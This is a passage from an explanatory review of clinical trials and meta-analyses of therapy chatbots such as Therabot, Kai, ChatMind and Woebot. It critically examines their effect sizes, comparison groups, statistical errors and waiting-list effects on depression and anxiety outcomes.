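| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Therabot's 3.5-point advantage over a waiting list is larger than Woebot's 2.5-point advantage over an e-book in the 2017 trial, but a waiting list is easier to outperform. People on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without Therabot. If Therabot's users would have improved as much on their own, slightly more than half of their 7.93-point improvement was not due to the program.

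According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, participants got prompts for the first 30 days and could then use Therabot unprompted for another four weeks. The eight-week result therefore does not show how long the benefit lasts once people stop using the chatbot. Staff also monitored the conversations, so the trial did not test a program running entirely on its own.

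In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), one of the researchers, Nicholas Jacobson, calls the results "comparable to what we would see" with gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so this comparison relies on other trials with other patients. The announcement also says that all Therabot users had a marked reduction in symptoms, but average scores cannot show that every user improved. Users spent an average of six hours with the program, which Jacobson likens to about eight therapy sessions. That is a fair comparison of time spent, but it doesn't show whether an hour with Therabot helps as much as an hour with a therapist.

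An October 2026 review, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, calls the trial important foundational evidence and says researchers should run larger trials, ideally with active comparators, before claiming a clinical benefit. The Kai trial was larger and had an active comparator.

### Kai against group therapy and a waiting list

Kai chats with users on WhatsApp or iMessage. It generates open conversation, but it also leads people through prepared exercises from CBT and several other therapies, and prompts them every morning and evening. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomised 995 distressed Israeli university students to Kai (336), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328) for twelve weeks.

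Software screened the students' messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged messages and could contact the student. A news release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team available at all hours. The trial therefore tested Kai together with this team, so a company offering the chatbot alone could not assume the same results, especially for safety.

A second article, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026), gives average anxiety (GAD-7) and depression (PHQ-9) scores for 977 students, apparently in the same trial.

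| | Group | Start | 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| | Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| | Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression | Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| | Group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| | Waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points with Kai. The gap of about 2 points between Kai and the waiting list arose largely because the students who were waiting got worse, which is unusual for people who join a trial because they feel bad. Anat Shoshani, the lead author, points out that the trial took place during a prolonged period of stress in Israel. That stress would have affected all three groups, so the comparison is still fair, but Kai may have mostly kept students from getting worse.

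The difference looks larger among students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. After twelve weeks, 52 of 92 such students in the Kai group scored below 10, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 on the waiting list. A drop from 10 to 9 counts as a success on this measure, so success doesn't necessarily mean recovery, but a difference this large is still hard to dismiss.

### A comparator that did not work

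The result that attracted attention was Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety. In the April paper, the Kai group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than the waiting list. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the therapy:

2.15 − 2.17 = −0.02 points

Students who used Kai did better than both those who went to group therapy and those who waited. But students who went to group therapy did no better on anxiety than those who waited, so both comparisons in effect showed only that Kai was better than no treatment.

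Therapy did not reduce anxiety in this trial, so the trial cannot show whether Kai works better than therapy normally does. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was 2.15 points. If a well-run therapy group normally lowers anxiety by 2 points more than waiting, Kai would be about as effective as therapy. If the normal benefit is 4 points, Kai would be nearly 2 points worse.

The adolescent trial of Woebot had a related weakness, since nobody knew whether its CBT group helped. Readers can see the problem in Shoshani and her co-authors' trial because it included a waiting list. Without one, the chatbot would have appeared clearly better than human therapists.

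It is not obvious why the group sessions failed to reduce anxiety. A licensed clinical psychologist led them for 90 minutes a week, and Shoshani and colleagues report that students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. That is about 15 hours, close to the 16 hours implied by average Kai use of 82 minutes a week. Facilitators delivered more than 90% of the planned content, and 91% of the students called the sessions helpful.

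The size of the groups may be part of the explanation. Each had about 20 members, twice as many as the hospital allowed in the adolescent trial. Even if the psychologist had said nothing, an equal share of the time would have given each student four and a half minutes per session. The sessions also covered material from CBT, two related therapies, mindfulness, positive psychology and group dynamics, which is a lot for twelve weeks. This was a real treatment, but a clinic would not necessarily choose it for anxiety.

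Another explanation, which Shoshani offers in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* (2026), is that anxiety often peaks at night or before an exam, when a weekly group cannot help. She is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes Kai, but says she "would not frame this as AI being 'better than therapy'".

Kai clearly beat group therapy on anxiety, but the therapy had no effect on anxiety. Depression is a better test because the therapy did help with it. After twelve weeks, the therapy group was 1.25 points better off than the waiting list. Kai's advantage over therapy was 0.65 points (P = .046), which was not significant at the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers used because they were testing five outcomes. The difference was still not significant three months later.

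The well-being results are more favourable to Kai. The researchers used the WHO-5, a five-question scale that asks, among other things, how often people have felt cheerful, so it measures mood more directly than the PHQ-9. In the April paper, Kai's users gained 9.16 points more than the waiting list and 5.72 points more than the therapy group, on a scale from 0 to 100. This implies that group therapy was about 3.4 points better than waiting, so Kai outperformed a treatment that had some benefit of its own. This is probably the best evidence so far that a generative chatbot can improve mood more than an active control, though the students knew which treatment they had and rated themselves.

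Lonely students seem to have gained most. Compared with the waiting list, Kai's advantage on anxiety was 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 points among those with low loneliness. The lonelier students also spent about twice as much time using it. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that they improved more because they used it more, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so this explanation has the same weakness as the comparison of high and low users of Wysa.

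The July article calls the trial preregistered, but gives a registration date of May 12, 2025, a month after data collection began. This matters little, since no twelve-week results could have existed by then. The article also reports twelve-week scores for all 977 students, although 348 of them were missing three months later and 39% of Kai's users had stopped using it by week twelve. The students received academic credit, which may have kept them answering questionnaires. If the researchers instead estimated some of the scores, they do not describe how.

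The students' average scores of 7 to 8 were in the mild range, and anyone already in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication was ineligible. In Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*, the investigators say such a system is best suited as an "adjunct or early intervention tool", which fits their data better than a claim that it could replace therapy.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

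Developers of therapy chatbots often argue that a general chatbot can't replace one built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), write that companion chatbots can be engaging but "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms. If the developers are right, a therapy chatbot should outperform a general one.

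Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested this with ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment in which the conversation moves from the user's problem and hopes to a small step that might improve things. The researchers asked 44 people to complete nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT. They told the ChatGPT group to talk for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. Another 43 people only answered questionnaires.

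The table gives each chatbot's advantage over questionnaires alone, as an effect size.

| Outcome | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Only the PHQ-9 results were significant, corresponding to advantages of 2.67 points for ChatMind and 2.47 points for ChatGPT. The smaller effects on the ODSIS, which also measures depression, are a reason for caution about the PHQ-9 result.

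ChatMind's result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (P = .046), and that was with a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given a corrected P of about .09. Kuta and her co-authors had registered a one-sided prediction before the trial, which justified the more lenient test. They had not registered a prediction about how ChatGPT would compare with questionnaires, and they treat that result as exploratory.

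On the PHQ-9, ChatMind users improved by 0.19 points more than ChatGPT users. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's, so either chatbot could be better by an amount that matters. The researchers describe the trial as a pilot and designed it to detect only a very large effect, with an effect size of 1.24. They calculated that this would take 16 people per group, and set a minimum of 26 to allow for dropouts.

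Many participants also dropped out. The article's text reports that 64% of the ChatMind group completed the final questionnaire, but its table of participants lists 66% of that group as dropouts. These figures conflict unless they measure different things. The researchers' test of attrition fits the table, which lists 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the control group as dropouts. If the table is right, the ChatMind result depends heavily on estimates for people who had dropped out.

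The participants were probably inclined to like ChatMind. The researchers recruited some of them through VOS, a well-being app from the same parent company, and the only reward was access to ChatMind. On average, participants already had favourable attitudes to AI, and those with the most favourable attitudes were more likely to stay. No clinician read the conversations, though ChatMind automatically directed users to helplines if they mentioned suicide or self-harm. The researchers relied on ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

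Even so, ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy chatbot, which is awkward for the makers of such chatbots. Like ELIZA in the MYLO trials, it offered conversation without a course of treatment. Perhaps the benefit comes from talking through a problem, and the therapeutic structure adds little. Perhaps ChatGPT supplied some structure of its own, since language models are trained on many self-help books. Or perhaps neither conversation did much, and both groups scored lower because they expected to feel better. A control group that only answers questionnaires cannot rule this out. The ChatGPT app ran on GPT-4o at the time, which OpenAI has since replaced, and nobody knows whether newer models would produce the same result.

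### Six months with an app in Mexico

The largest of these trials is the Mexican study of Mindsurf by Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez. According to their summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (September 2026), access to the app improved women's mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations over six months. The share with moderate or worse depression was 12.6 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the share with moderate or worse anxiety was 8.7 points lower. The women who kept the app for longer gained nothing extra.

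For every eight women who got access, about one fewer had moderate or worse depression. This result is easier to interpret than an average difference in scores, and with 1,964 participants it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is smaller than in the Therabot trial, but women could join this trial with only mild distress, and the researchers followed them for much longer.

Use fell from 82% of the women in the first week to 22% at three months, yet the benefit persisted. This makes sense if the app works by teaching a few techniques, which people can keep using after they delete the app. Being given something may also have changed how the women answered questions about their mental health. But they also missed fewer days of work and went out more often, which is harder to explain that way, though these results too may be self-reported.

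Some of the benefit could have come from human therapists, because women with the app were 5 percentage points more likely to use psychotherapy. But even if every one of those additional patients had recovered from moderate depression because of the therapy, that would explain only 5 of the 12.6 points.

The trial is less informative about generative AI. Mindsurf has a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments besides its chatbot, and the women in the control group did not get a version without the chatbot, so the trial cannot isolate the chatbot's effect. Angelucci and colleagues describe the agent as trained for mental health support and restricted to topics related to CBT. The restriction suggests a generative model, since a scripted chatbot would not need one, but the description does not confirm this. People at the company also reviewed worrying messages.

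### A year with Rosie

Rosie is a generative chatbot for pregnant women and new parents. In a trial published in late 2026, Norell and colleagues randomised 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minority groups to Rosie or to a club that sent them a children's book every month. Gallagher reports no difference in depression or anxiety after a year. The Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, which measures depression, and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, which measures anxiety.

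Unlike the small NHS trial of Wysa, this trial was large enough for its null result to be informative. The confidence interval for depression runs from 1.05 points in Rosie's favour to 0.59 points in the book club's, so it excludes the 2-point benefit that the NHS researchers considered worthwhile.

But the participants had few symptoms to treat. Their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3, so half of them could improve by 3 points at most. The Woebot trials with new mothers had the same problem to a lesser degree. A chatbot might also have helped the minority with serious symptoms without changing the average much. The trial did not find this either, but its estimate is imprecise. Moderate or severe depression was 1.28 times as common with Rosie, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 2.36.

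Rosie is also a different kind of program from Therabot or Kai. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, the report of its 2023 pilot, describes a tool for answering questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. When the pilot version detected a possible emergency, it sent helpline details, and a clinical social worker contacted the user within 24 hours. Reliable answers about a baby's rash may be useful and reassuring, but there is no strong reason to expect them to relieve depression a year later. The trial is good evidence that a health information chatbot does not improve the mood of people who are mostly well, but it does not show that generative therapy fails.

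In a secondary result, participants who used Rosie more had higher anxiety scores, by 1.63 points, whereas Kai's heavier users had lower ones. Rosie's users earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, which may have encouraged use, but anxious parents also have more to ask. The researchers warn against reading the correlation as causal, and the same warning applies to correlations that favour the chatbot, as Kai's does.

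### Generative against scripted

The table lists trials of both kinds of chatbot. The last column shows roughly how many points better the chatbot group did on a depression scale than the comparison group. Some figures are gaps between final scores, and others are differences in improvement.

| Chatbot | Type | Participants | Comparator | Length | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Generative | Adults with clinically significant symptoms | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
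| Wysa, Canada | Scripted | Adults with arthritis or diabetes | No treatment | 4 weeks | 3.1 |
| ChatMind | Generative | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Questionnaires | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
| Woebot, 2017 | Scripted | Students with symptoms | E-book | 2 weeks | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT | Generative | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Questionnaires | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Kai | Generative, with prepared exercises | Distressed students | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 2.0 |
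| Woebot, 2026 | Scripted | New mothers with at least mild symptoms | Waiting list | 8 weeks | 0.7 |
| Rosie | Generative | Pregnant women and new parents | Book club | 1 year | 0.2 |
| Woebot, 2021 | Scripted | Adults with substance problems | Waiting list | 8 weeks | −0.1 |

Generative chatbots do somewhat better on average in this table, but their results overlap almost completely with those of scripted chatbots, and the trials differ in too many other ways for the average to mean much. Therabot's participants had more severe symptoms than most participants in the other trials, so they had more room to improve. The scripted Woebot has the two weakest results against a waiting list, but in one of those trials its lessons were mainly about drinking and drugs, and in the other the mothers rarely opened the app.

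The figures for use do not show a consistent advantage for generative chatbots. A program that understands what someone types should be less frustrating, so people could plausibly use it more and benefit more. Kai's users were active on three days a week over twelve weeks, which is good for a mental health app, but only 17 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions. Students who used the scripted Woebot in 2017 checked in about 12 times in two weeks. Reminders, payments and academic credit probably affect these numbers as much as how the chatbot composes its replies.

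A direct comparison would give similar people the same program and vary only whether the replies are scripted or generated. Campellone and colleagues did this with Woebot, but their two-week trial was too small to detect a difference in symptoms reliably. If generated replies lowered PHQ-9 scores by 1 point more than scripted ones, that would be a worthwhile improvement on a benefit of 2 or 3 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 6, the effect size would be 0.17, and a trial would need about 570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

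## What do the pooled analyses show, and why do they disagree?

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, mostly find that people who use a chatbot for a few weeks end up slightly to moderately less depressed than people in comparison groups. Estimates of the effect on anxiety range from almost none to as large as the effect on depression. The analyses disagree partly because researchers chose different trials and comparison groups. A data-entry error also seems to account for much of one of the larger estimates.

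### How a meta-analysis combines trials

A meta-analysis takes an effect size from each trial and calculates a weighted average. In the simplest version, the weight depends only on the trial's standard error, which measures how imprecise its result is:

weight = 1 ÷ standard error²

Large trials have small standard errors, so they dominate the pooled result. In the 2026 analysis by Huang and colleagues, for example, the largest trial tested a Canadian student program called Minder and had 1,210 of the 2,220 participants. The smallest, a South Korean trial of Woebot, had 18. With weights based on standard errors, the Minder trial would count about 120 times as much as the Korean one.

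That makes sense if all the trials estimate the same effect, but they tested different programs on different people. Most researchers therefore use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial and adds the variance of those true effects, τ², to the formula:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

Adding the same τ² to every trial's variance makes the trials' weights more equal. Huang and colleagues' results imply a τ² of roughly 0.15. At that value, Minder would get less than four times the weight of the Korean trial. Small trials therefore have more influence, although they are often less reliable.

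Heterogeneity is the variation between trials that chance does not explain, and researchers usually report it as I². To calculate it, they first find how many standard errors each trial's result is from the average, then square those distances and add them up to get Q. If the trials differed only by chance, Q would be about one less than the number of trials.

I² = (Q − (number of trials − 1)) ÷ Q

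Huang and colleagues report an I² of 87% for 11 trials, so Q was about 77 instead of the expected 10. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, I² is a percentage and doesn't measure how far the true effects differ. Very large trials can have a high I² even if their effects differ by an amount no patient would notice.

A prediction interval is more useful for that purpose. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found an average effect on depression of −0.40 across ten trials, where a negative number means fewer symptoms with the chatbot. The standard error was about 0.115, and τ² was 0.077.

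95% confidence interval: −0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.115 ≈ −0.62 to −0.17

95% prediction interval: −0.40 ± 2.31 × √(0.115² + 0.077) ≈ −1.09 to 0.30

The confidence interval is the plausible range for the average effect. The prediction interval is the plausible range for the true effect in a new, similar trial, so it is the better guide for a clinic considering a particular chatbot. On these figures, chatbots help on average, but the true effect would be zero or harmful in roughly one in ten new trials.

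### The estimates side by side

*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of CBT chatbots that process users' language. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarised 14 earlier reviews, including one that reviewers often cite, an analysis of 18 trials.

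Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals. Zhang et al. and Hang et al. report benefits as positive numbers, so their signs are reversed here.

| Analysis | Trials | Participants | Depression | Anxiety | Comparators allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-trial analysis, in Tieu and colleagues | 18 | 3,477 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.17) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | Waiting list, no treatment, usual care, books, information, virtual reality therapy |
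| Zhang and colleagues, generative or hybrid chatbots | 14 | About 2,375 | −0.49 (−0.96 to −0.03) | −0.43 (−1.03 to 0.18) | Anything without a chatbot |
| Hang and colleagues, CBT chatbots | 15 | 1,737 | −0.36 (−0.51 to −0.20) | −0.18 (−0.31 to −0.05) | Minimal and active controls |
| Huang and colleagues, "AI-driven" chatbots | 11 | 2,220 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not pooled | Any |
| Shao and colleagues, university students | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | Not totalled | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) | Minimal controls |
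| Shao and colleagues, university students | 2 | 219 | 0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) | 0.19 (−0.56 to 0.94) | Another chatbot (ELIZA) |
| Yuan and colleagues, CBT chatbots | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | 1,301 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | Books, usual care, waiting list |

Zhang and colleagues report 6,314 participants across 14 trials, but the trial sizes they list add up to 2,375. They may have counted some people once for each outcome.

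These analyses draw on overlapping sets of trials, so they do not independently confirm one another. Eight of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' analysis are also in Hang and colleagues' analysis. Across the 14 reviews that Tieu and colleagues examined, 107 studies appear a total of 195 times.

Tieu and colleagues also repeat the claim that the effect on depression in the 18-trial analysis is similar to that of face-to-face therapy. But they don't list face-to-face therapy among that analysis's comparators, though some patients in usual care may have received it. Hang and colleagues cite an effect on depression of 0.79 for CBT in general, about three times the effect in the 18-trial analysis.

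### How one Woebot trial distorted a result

Huang and colleagues report an average effect of −0.46, with a confidence interval from −1.02 to 0.10 and a prediction interval from −1.50 to 0.58. They also report P = .01, which is inconsistent with the confidence interval. If a 95% confidence interval includes zero, the matching P value must be above .05, and here it would be about .10.

The interval and the P value probably come from different methods. Huang and colleagues calculated the interval with the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which bases the uncertainty on how much the trials' results differ and allows for the small number of trials. They also ran a conventional analysis for comparison. A P value of .01 would fit a conventional interval of about −0.81 to −0.11, so they probably kept the P value from that analysis by mistake. Their discussion treats the effect as nonsignificant, which is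 the correct reading of the interval.

A bigger problem is the 2017 Woebot trial, which Huang and colleagues include with an effect of −3.30. They call this effect "exceptionally large" but do not question it. The trial's own paper, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, reports an effect of 0.44 in Woebot's favour.

They seem to have mistaken standard errors for standard deviations, which are several times larger in a trial of this size. The Woebot paper prints standard errors of 0.71 and 0.81 beside the final depression scores. Treating them as standard deviations gives:

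(13.67 − 11.14) ÷ 0.76 ≈ 3.3

Here 0.76 combines the two standard errors. With the usual small-sample correction and the group sizes Huang and colleagues list, the calculation reproduces their figure and its interval (−4.12 to −2.48) to two decimal places.

Leaving out the Woebot trial lowered I² from 87% to 60%, so much of the apparent disagreement between trials came from this one result. Without it, the average effect might be about −0.21, which is the effect in a subgroup that seems to include every trial except the 2017 Woebot trial and the trial of XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot. If the standard deviation is 6 points, as in the Woebot trial, this is a benefit of about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 instead of 2.8.

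Other teams avoided the error. Shao and colleagues did not treat standard errors as standard deviations, and they left the Woebot trial out of their average. Yuan and colleagues included it, but their five trials with books as comparators, including Woebot's, had similar effects (I² of 17%). That would not be possible if Woebot's effect had been entered as −3.30.

### Different programs and comparators

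Researchers disagree about which chatbots count as AI. Tieu et al. found that one review calls Woebot AI-driven and another calls it retrieval-based, meaning it selects from prepared replies. Yuan et al. and Zhang et al. class XiaoE as generative, while Hang et al. class it as both retrieval-based and generative.

Zhang and colleagues' analysis includes chatbots with the widest range of purposes. Besides the therapy chatbot Therabot, it covers chatbots that gave patients information before surgery and others that helped students practise English. Some of those trials measured anxiety about an operation or about speaking a foreign language, so the average effect on anxiety is weak evidence of how well chatbots treat an anxiety disorder.

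Pooled analyses also differ in which participants they include from the same trial. Emohaa, a Chinese program, combines a CBT chatbot with one for emotional support, and its trial tested more than one version. Huang and colleagues included 70 people from the chatbot groups, while Yuan and colleagues included 142. Both compared them with the same 105 controls.

Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect when chatbots were compared with books (−0.53) than with waiting lists (−0.19) or usual care (−0.09). In Hang and colleagues' analysis, the effect was also largest against active controls, though the differences were not significant. Both results are unexpected, because minimal controls such as waiting lists tend to inflate effects.

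This is weak evidence that chatbots outperform good alternatives, because the comparison groups are labelled inconsistently. Hang and colleagues count the usual care in a Woebot trial with new mothers as an active control, but classify the CBT workbook in the Polish trial of Fido as information only. The trials of XiaoE and XiaoNan, another Chinese chatbot, both used books as comparators and found unusually large effects, averaging −0.82, so the pattern may reflect those two programs more than the books.

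Only Shao and colleagues kept minimal and active controls completely apart. Their interval for active controls is wide partly because it comes from two trials, and with so few the Hartung-Knapp adjustment multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. A conventional calculation would give an interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.43, which would still not show that MYLO, the chatbot in both trials, was better than ELIZA.

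### Small trials and missing trials

Results from small, unbiased trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average. When most lean towards a benefit, one possible reason is publication bias, meaning that small trials with disappointing results were never published. Yuan and colleagues used Egger's test, which checks for this lopsidedness, and found it for depression (P = .031).

The pooled effect depends on how the trials are weighted. The subgroup results appear to use simple weights, which favour large trials, and imply an overall effect of about −0.25. The random-effects average, which gives small trials more influence, is −0.40. The largest trial, with 487 people in Malawi, found an effect of only −0.07.

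Researchers sometimes try to correct for missing trials with trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary trials until the results look symmetrical. This reduced Huang and colleagues' estimate from −0.46 to −0.13. But the mistaken Woebot figure helps cause the asymmetry, so the corrected estimate is not reliable either. Trim-and-fill added no trials for depression in Yuan and colleagues' or Hang and colleagues' analyses.

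Zhang and colleagues used a different method and concluded that significant results were about 3.5 times as likely to be included as non-significant ones. Their correction raised the average effect from 0.41 to 0.54 in favour of chatbots. This is hard to interpret, because correcting for missing null results should normally lower the average.

Small trials can also have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as closer contact with participants. But some results are certainly missing, including those of the unpublished Harvard trial of Wysa. With 289 participants, it would be the second largest trial in Yuan and colleagues' analysis.

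### Can reviewers tell which trials are good?

Reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias, but different teams can rate the same trial differently. Huang and colleagues gave a low-risk rating to a Hong Kong trial that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline, but Zhang and colleagues rated it high risk. Huang and colleagues also rated the South Korean Woebot trial low risk, although only 3 of the 10 people in its control group contributed to the result.

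Hang and colleagues found larger effects in trials that met more of their quality criteria, and suggest that the literature may underestimate how well these chatbots work. This is possible, but they had only 13 trials for depression, so one or two good trials with large effects could have produced the pattern. They also did not register their analysis in advance. Their listed affiliations include Lingxin AI, apparently the company behind Emohaa, whose trial is in the analysis.

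The teams agree more closely on the certainty of the evidence. Yuan and colleagues rate it low for both depression and anxiety, and Huang and colleagues rate it very low for depression. Shao and colleagues rate it low for comparisons with minimal controls and very low for comparisons with other chatbots.

### Depression and anxiety

For depression, the pooled results support a small average benefit over mostly minimal controls at the end of the program, plausibly an effect size of 0.2 to 0.4, or about 1 to 2.5 points on the PHQ-9. The direction of the effect is the same in every analysis except Shao and colleagues' comparison with ELIZA. But the prediction intervals in the analyses by Yuan, Huang and Zhang and their colleagues all include zero, so an average benefit is not evidence that any particular chatbot works.

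There is less evidence that the benefit lasts. Yuan and colleagues did not pool follow-up results because few trials had them and the timing varied. Among the reviews Tieu and colleagues collected, the one with the most studies (32) found no significant long-term effects.

The evidence that chatbots reduce anxiety is weaker. The eight trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled had consistent results (I² of 0%), with an average effect of almost exactly zero. The confidence interval excludes a benefit larger than 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on the GAD-7 if the standard deviation is 5. Hang and colleagues found a small benefit of 0.18, but it fell to a nonsignificant 0.12 after trim-and-fill. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they included the Canadian trial of Wysa and the first Tess trial, both of which reported less anxiety with the chatbot.

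Shao and colleagues' much larger effect comes from only four trials, including the Kai trial of 995 students. In that trial, anxiety rose among students on the waiting list, so it is risky to assume that chatbots would have the same advantage elsewhere.

Yuan et al. and Hang et al. both suggest that chatbots do less for anxiety because they rarely use exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Each team found only one trial that included it. This explanation is sensible because exposure is a standard treatment for anxiety, but nobody has tested it by comparing the same chatbot with and without exposure.

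### Does the type of chatbot change the effect?

None of these analyses reliably shows that generative chatbots work better than retrieval-based ones. Yuan and colleagues found almost the same effect on depression for retrieval-based chatbots (−0.25) and generative ones (−0.27). But their generative group consisted of XiaoE and Emohaa, from papers published in 2022 and 2023. It did not include Therabot or Kai, so we can infer little about the newer programs from this comparison.

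Tieu and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that rule-based chatbots are more effective than AI chatbots. In one of the two analyses they rely on, rule-based chatbots had a significant effect on depression of −0.27, and AI chatbots had a nonsignificant effect of −0.41. The AI estimate is larger but much less precise, with a confidence interval from −1.55 to 0.73. In the other analysis, the effects on depression were nearly the same, at −0.85 and −0.82.

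Zhang and colleagues report that chatbots designed mainly for social interaction did better than those designed for specific tasks, by 0.76 in their fullest analysis (P = .04). But the task group includes the programs for surgical information and English practice, so the difference may only mean that chatbots relieve distress better when they are designed to.

Hang and colleagues found a much larger effect on depression for chatbots that combine text with voice or images (−0.82) than for the rest (−0.24). Yuan and colleagues found no such advantage, with effects of −0.22 for combined formats and −0.29 for text alone. Hang and colleagues' combined group contained only XiaoE and XiaoNan. The advantage disappeared when Yuan and colleagues added two more programs to that group, one of which Hang and colleagues had classified as text-based.

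## How could a trial show a benefit that the chatbot did not cause?

Random assignment protects a trial against anything that affects both groups equally, such as regression to the mean. A trial can still show a false or exaggerated benefit if something other than the chatbot affects one group more than the other, and the way a trial treats its comparison group often creates such a difference. Researchers have measured some of these effects fairly well in trials of psychotherapy and mental health apps, but have hardly measured others.

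### Waiting lists

People on a waiting list may put off tackling their problem because they know that help is coming. *The Other Side of the Coin*, an article about the harm that negative expectations can do, mentions two possible reasons why they sometimes get worse. They may expect to do badly without treatment, or they may give up their own ways of coping while they wait for something more promising. In either case, the chatbot would look better by comparison without having helped anyone more.

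The best measurements come from psychotherapy. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an average effect of 0.95 standard deviations in trials that compared it with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials that compared it with usual care, the care patients would ordinarily get. The difference of 0.32 is about as large as the benefit of antidepressants over placebo. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 6 points, the difference is about 2 points.

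Patients who got therapy improved by about the same amount whether the trial compared them with people on a waiting list or people in usual care. But people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations, while people in usual care improved by 0.64. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waiting lists artificially reduce improvement. However, usual care often includes some treatment, which may explain the difference instead.

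Comparing waiting lists with no treatment would be more informative, because neither group gets any help. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes an earlier review by Mohr and colleagues in which therapies had larger effects against waiting lists than against no treatment. That suggests being on a waiting list does some harm. But the same review also found large effects against usual care, which doesn't fit the newer analysis.

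Two experiments isolated the effect of being told to wait, both in people worried about their drinking. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, sent the same personal feedback to 185 problem drinkers. They told half that this was the treatment and the other half that treatment would follow in four weeks. The groups did not differ overall on any of the three planned measures of drinking. But among people who had already begun to cut down, those told to wait had about six more drinks a week than the others.

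A much larger experiment, *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024), found a smaller effect. It randomised 3,388 people who had looked for help online, and those who did not have to wait reported drinking about 5% less a month later than those told to wait. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17% less to 8% more, and only 954 people answered the follow-up. Being told to wait may have a small effect or none, at least on drinking. Nobody seems to have run this experiment for depression yet, so I would not assume the same there.

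For apps in general, the type of control group seems to matter. The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* summarises a meta-analysis of 176 trials by Linardon and colleagues, who found larger effects against inactive controls than against placebos or usual care. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* reports that 64 of 110 studies of self-guided apps used only waiting lists or other passive controls.

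Analyses of chatbot trials alone, such as the one by Yuan and colleagues, do not show this pattern. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* gives an effect on depression of 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones, a difference that was not significant. Inconsistent labelling of comparators may again partly explain this. For instance, *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* groups the e-book from the first Woebot trial with sham apps.

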